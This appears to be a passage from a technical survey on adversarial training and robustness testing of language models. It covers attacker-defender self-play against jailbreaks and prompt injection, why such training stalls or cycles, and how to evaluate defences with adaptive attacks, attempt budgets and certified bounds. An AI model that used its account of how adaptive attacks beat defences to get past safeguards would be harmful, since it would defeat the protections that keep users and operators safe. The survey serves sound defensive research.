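Its theorem states that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's response to every prompt is rated at least 0, which counts as safe. If the response to some prompt were rated −0.5, the attacker could send only that prompt, so the average rating at equilibrium could be no higher than −0.5. But if refusals are always rated at least 0, the defender would do better by refusing everything, so this would not be an equilibrium.

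The argument requires the two rewards to be exact opposites. If the attacker also loses points for strange prompts, it may never send one in a rare language, and the defender could answer that prompt unsafely without either side having a reason to change. *MAGIC* (2026) therefore uses a stricter condition called a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender gives its best response to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. This definition assumes most of the desired conclusion, which is that the defender behaves well even on prompts it never receives. Training does not guarantee this, because it updates the defender only on prompts the attacker sends.

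Neither guarantee shows that training reaches an equilibrium, and Balcan and colleagues' result for linear classifiers gives reason to doubt that it does. "Safe" also means only that the reward model rates the output as safe. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* warns that the guarantee is lost if either the attacker or the defender is held fixed, but training on a fixed set of injections made the Qwen model much more robust.

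The attacker can be useful even without an equilibrium. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) also trains two models against each other and recommends keeping the attacker afterwards to test other models.

### Stalling, collapse and cycles

Joint training can stall when the attacker or the defender gets too far ahead. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains both with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. If every attack fails and earns the same reward, there is nothing to reinforce. If an attack works once in a thousand tries, a group of 15 attempts contains a success only 1.5% of the time. The paper therefore trains the attacker on a curriculum first, so that the defender doesn't dominate, and uses more detailed reward signals than success or failure.

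An attacker can also settle on one kind of attack, which Wallace and colleagues found often happened when it faced a single defender. Against several defenders with different strengths, it had to look for each one's weakness. After the researchers trained an attacker against nine frozen models, attacks that worked on one often failed on others.

Training can also cycle without lasting progress. Suppose a defender learns to distrust fake administrators but forgets how to handle fake test requirements. The attacker switches to test requirements, the defender relearns that defence and forgets the other, and both are back where they started. Success rates during training rise and fall whether or not the defender is making lasting progress, so they can't be used to detect this cycling. Wallace and colleagues saw such rises and dips, so they matched attackers and defenders from different points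 in the run. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender, and the defender's resistance to attacks outside its training rose fairly steadily, so in that experiment at least, the two models were not just repeating old strategies.

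## Testing whether a model trained this way is robust

An attack can fail because the model is robust or because the search was weak. An attack can also appear to succeed only because it changed the input's correct answer. Testing therefore starts with checking that the allowed changes preserve the correct answer, since a stronger search over invalid changes only finds more invalid examples.

### Check that the changes preserve the label

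In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues examined two published word-substitution attacks, TextFooler and a genetic attack. They asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved a text's meaning, where 4 meant "agree". TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70.

"Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language" kept TextFooler's search but tightened its filters for meaning and grammar until the average human rating was about 4 out of 5. This reduced the attack's success rate against BERT from 85–95% to 5–15% across five data sets.

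The filters affected the success rate far more than the search method did. On short film reviews, TextFooler's greedy search succeeded in 91.1% of cases with the loose filters and 10.6% with the strict ones. The genetic search ran the model over 40 times as often, and succeeded in 95.0% of cases with the loose filters and 12.0% with the strict ones. A defence that cuts TextFooler's success rate from 90% to 50% may therefore have trained the model mostly to ignore changes that should affect its answer.

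Automatic filters are not enough to establish that successful attacks on text are valid. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that four common ways of choosing substitutes produce many invalid words, and that the usual similarity and grammar filters miss many of the resulting invalid examples. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 people judged more than 3,000 texts, including the output of nine attacks, and the changes often altered how they understood a text. Someone therefore has to read a random sample of the successful attacks. If a sample of 100 contains no invalid changes, the share of invalid attacks among all the successful ones is probably below 3%.

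For code, one can run the program to check whether an edit changes its behavior. Even published transformations are worth checking. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) checked 39 of them by hand and found that 23 changed what the function does. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) accepts an edit only if every test in the project's test suite gives the same result as before. Such tests can expose a broken edit, but they can't prove that an edit preserves behavior because they cover only some inputs.

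An edit can also preserve a program's behaviour but look odd. In *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) give an example in which an earlier attack, MHM, renamed the variable `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. Their own attack, ALERT, uses a code model to generate names that fit the context, and it renamed the same variable to `queue`. Four programmers rated 100 altered C functions from each attack on a scale from 1 (very unnatural) to 5 (very natural). ALERT's names averaged close to 4 and MHM's about 2.

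Attacks on code models look stronger when they can give variables unnatural names. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023) measured average success rates of 57.8% for the MHM attack and 20.3% for ALERT, although ALERT queried the model more often. When Yang and colleagues restricted MHM to the same natural names as ALERT, the order reversed. On CodeBERT, a pretrained code model, MHM succeeded 25.0% of the time and ALERT 39.1%. MHM's advantage therefore seems to come from its choice of names and not from its search.

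Whether odd names should count depends on the attacker. Someone who submits code to an open-source project has to get it past a reviewer, but someone who distributes malware does not.

### Attack with a stronger search, adapted to the defence

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. If the defenders then change the defence, they need to test it against a new attack. The paper compares this final attack to measuring accuracy on test data, which developers should not use to tune a model.

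It also recommends counting the model as correct on an input only if every attack fails on that input, rather than reporting accuracy under the attack that works best on average. Suppose a model classifies 100 texts correctly. One attack fools it on the first 30 and another on the next 30. Accuracy is 70% under either attack alone, but 40% against an attacker who tries both.

Defenders often find it hard to attack their own work. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, so running a standard set of attacks does not replace studying the defence.

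Text has its own version of gradient masking. SAFER classifies many random variants of a text and takes a vote. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, found that it kept 78.6% accuracy under TextFooler when the attacker saw the vote shares. When they averaged the classifier's scores instead of counting votes, accuracy was 31.8%. Votes are often nearly unanimous, so a damaging swap may not move them at all, and a search that follows the output gets no hint that it is on the right track. The averaged model is a different classifier, so 31.8% is not the true robustness of the voting one. However, the gap suggests that much of the 78.6% came from hiding information from the attack. (SAFER's certificate does not depend on this, because it covers the vote under any allowed substitution.)

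The same problem is widespread in defences for chatbots. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks with large computing budgets succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Meta-SecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but an adaptive search reached 96%. A detector trained with a min-max objective also failed, so training with that objective is not by itself evidence of robustness.

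Nasr and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank the defences, because they used different benchmarks and attacks for each. They also recommend including human attackers. People succeeded in all of a selected set of scenarios and the automated search in 69%, though this compares the combined efforts of many people with one algorithm. A model that judges whether an attack worked can make mistakes, so the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

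### Report how many attempts the attacker had

If every attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-0.99^n.$$

If a model blocks 99% of attacks and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% for 10 attempts, 63% for 100 and 99.97% for 800. The model would give almost no protection against an attacker who can make hundreds of attempts.

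Real attempts are not independent. Suppose a model always fails on 1% of tasks and never fails on the others. The attack's average success rate per attempt is again 1%, but it is still 1% after 800 attempts, because repeating an attack on a secure task achieves nothing. But an attacker who learns from each failure can make later attempts much more likely to succeed than the first. Testers therefore have to measure the success rate over 800 attempts, because they can't calculate it from the rate for one.

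An attack's success rate means little without its budget, the number of attempts allowed. Chen and colleagues report a success rate of 8.8% against their defended Qwen model with up to 800 attempts per task. The same rate with a single attempt would be much weaker evidence of robustness. Reporting the rate at several budgets helps, because a rate that is still rising at the largest budget shows that the attack stopped too early.

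### Try every allowed version where possible

Testing every allowed version of an input removes any doubt about whether a search missed one that the model gets wrong. Huang and colleagues count 2,951 versions of the sentence "you've seen them a million times" with up to three typing errors. A small classifier can process all of them. If it labels every version correctly, it is robust to those errors on that sentence.

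Longer texts have too many versions to enumerate, but an evaluator can still use enumeration to test the search by limiting the attacker to one or two changes, or using only the shortest texts, and running both methods. If enumeration finds a successful attack on 40 of 100 texts and the search finds one on 30, the search misses a quarter of the vulnerable texts. It will probably miss more when the attacker is allowed more changes, because the number of combinations grows quickly.

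### Put limits on both sides of the true value

When the perturbations can't all be enumerated, one can still report the certified accuracy next to the accuracy under the strongest attack. Suppose that out of 1,000 texts, a certificate covers 600 and the strongest attack leaves 750 correct. Then true robust accuracy is between 60% and 75%. The 150 texts that are neither certified nor broken are worth further work, with either a longer search or a tighter bound. If an attack succeeds on a text that has an exact certificate, either there is a bug or the two methods use different perturbation sets.

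Most large language models have no useful certificate, which leaves only the upper limit.

### Try changes that training did not include

A model can resist every substitution on its training list and still fail on a synonym not on the list. Li and colleagues tested for this by comparing eleven text defences, all using BERT, under the same rules on AG News articles and IMDB film reviews. The attacker could choose from up to 50 substitutes per word and change at most 30% of the words in a news article or 10% in a review. The altered text had to score at least 0.84 for similarity to the original, and the number of model evaluations could not exceed 50 times the length of the text.

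The defenders could not use the attacker's synonym list. They built their own from a different set of embeddings, although the two lists overlapped considerably. The table gives accuracy on unaltered text and under two of the three attacks:

| Defence | AG News: unaltered | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | IMDB: unaltered | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
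| Offline adversarial examples | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| PGD on embeddings | 94.7% | 24.8% | 39.4% | 93.2% | 26.0% | 21.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble | 93.9% | 28.7% | 42.4% | 90.4% | 28.0% | 27.0% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 32.7% | 87.8% | 19.4% | 11.0% |
| SAFER, averaged scores | 94.3% | 31.8% | 39.3% | 91.5% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
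| RanMASK (hides random words) | 91.7% | 37.9% | 49.5% | 92.3% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

FreeLB++, Li and colleagues' own variant of FreeLB, takes more gradient steps and drops the limit on the size of the perturbation. It did best against every attack tested, except for BERT-Attack on AG News, where RanMASK did best.

The ranking differs from what the original papers suggested. The papers on SAFER, the Dirichlet method and ASCC had all given the defence the same synonyms as the attacker. When Li and colleagues did the same, accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 31.8% to 46.6% for SAFER, from 28.7% to 44.9% for the Dirichlet method and from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC. A large part of the reported robustness therefore depended on the defence having the attacker's synonym list. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, ASCC had beaten training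 with a ball around each word by a wide margin. In Li and colleagues' tests, FreeLB, which uses such a ball, did at least as well as ASCC in every column.

Some of the differences between methods come from their settings. PGD on embeddings does poorly in the table, but in a separate test with a larger radius it reached 45.2% accuracy under TextFooler on AG News, almost as high as FreeLB at the same radius. A fair comparison therefore requires tuning every method, including the older ones.

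The comparison also falls short on the earlier checks. None of the three attacks was adapted to a particular defence, and all of them use greedy search. The similarity threshold of 0.84 is well below the 0.98 that Morris and colleagues needed before people agreed that the changes preserved meaning. The two thresholds may rely on different encoders, but many of the changes in this test are probably still invalid.

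### Measure performance without an attack

Attack success rates usually exclude inputs that the model already misclassifies, which can make a poor model look robust. Suppose one model classifies 95% of unaltered texts correctly and an attack succeeds on half of those, leaving 47.5% correct. Another classifies only 60% correctly and the attack succeeds on a quarter of those, leaving 45%. The second model has half the attack success rate but is less accurate both with and without an attack.

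In Li and colleagues' test, ASCC lowered accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews by 4.3 points, while FreeLB++ raised it by 1.1. The equivalent check for a chatbot is a test such as XSTest, run with the chat template in place.

The pattern of results often indicates what went wrong:

| Symptom | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The model resists the training attack but not a longer search over the same changes | Inner step: the training search was too weak |
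| Training loss under attack drops suddenly while a stronger attack starts to succeed | Inner step: the model has learned to defeat the search |
| Readers disagree with the original label on altered inputs | Perturbation set: the filters are too loose |
| The model resists its own synonym list but not another one | Perturbation set: too narrow |
| Accuracy on unaltered inputs falls sharply, or a chatbot refuses harmless requests | Perturbation set: too large or partly invalid, or too much weight on the adversarial loss |
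| An attack that ignores gradients or scores does better than one that uses them | Evaluation: the defence hides information from the attack |
| The success rate is still rising at the largest budget | Evaluation: too few attempts |
| The certified accuracy is far below the accuracy under attack | Evaluation: a loose bound, a weak attack or both |
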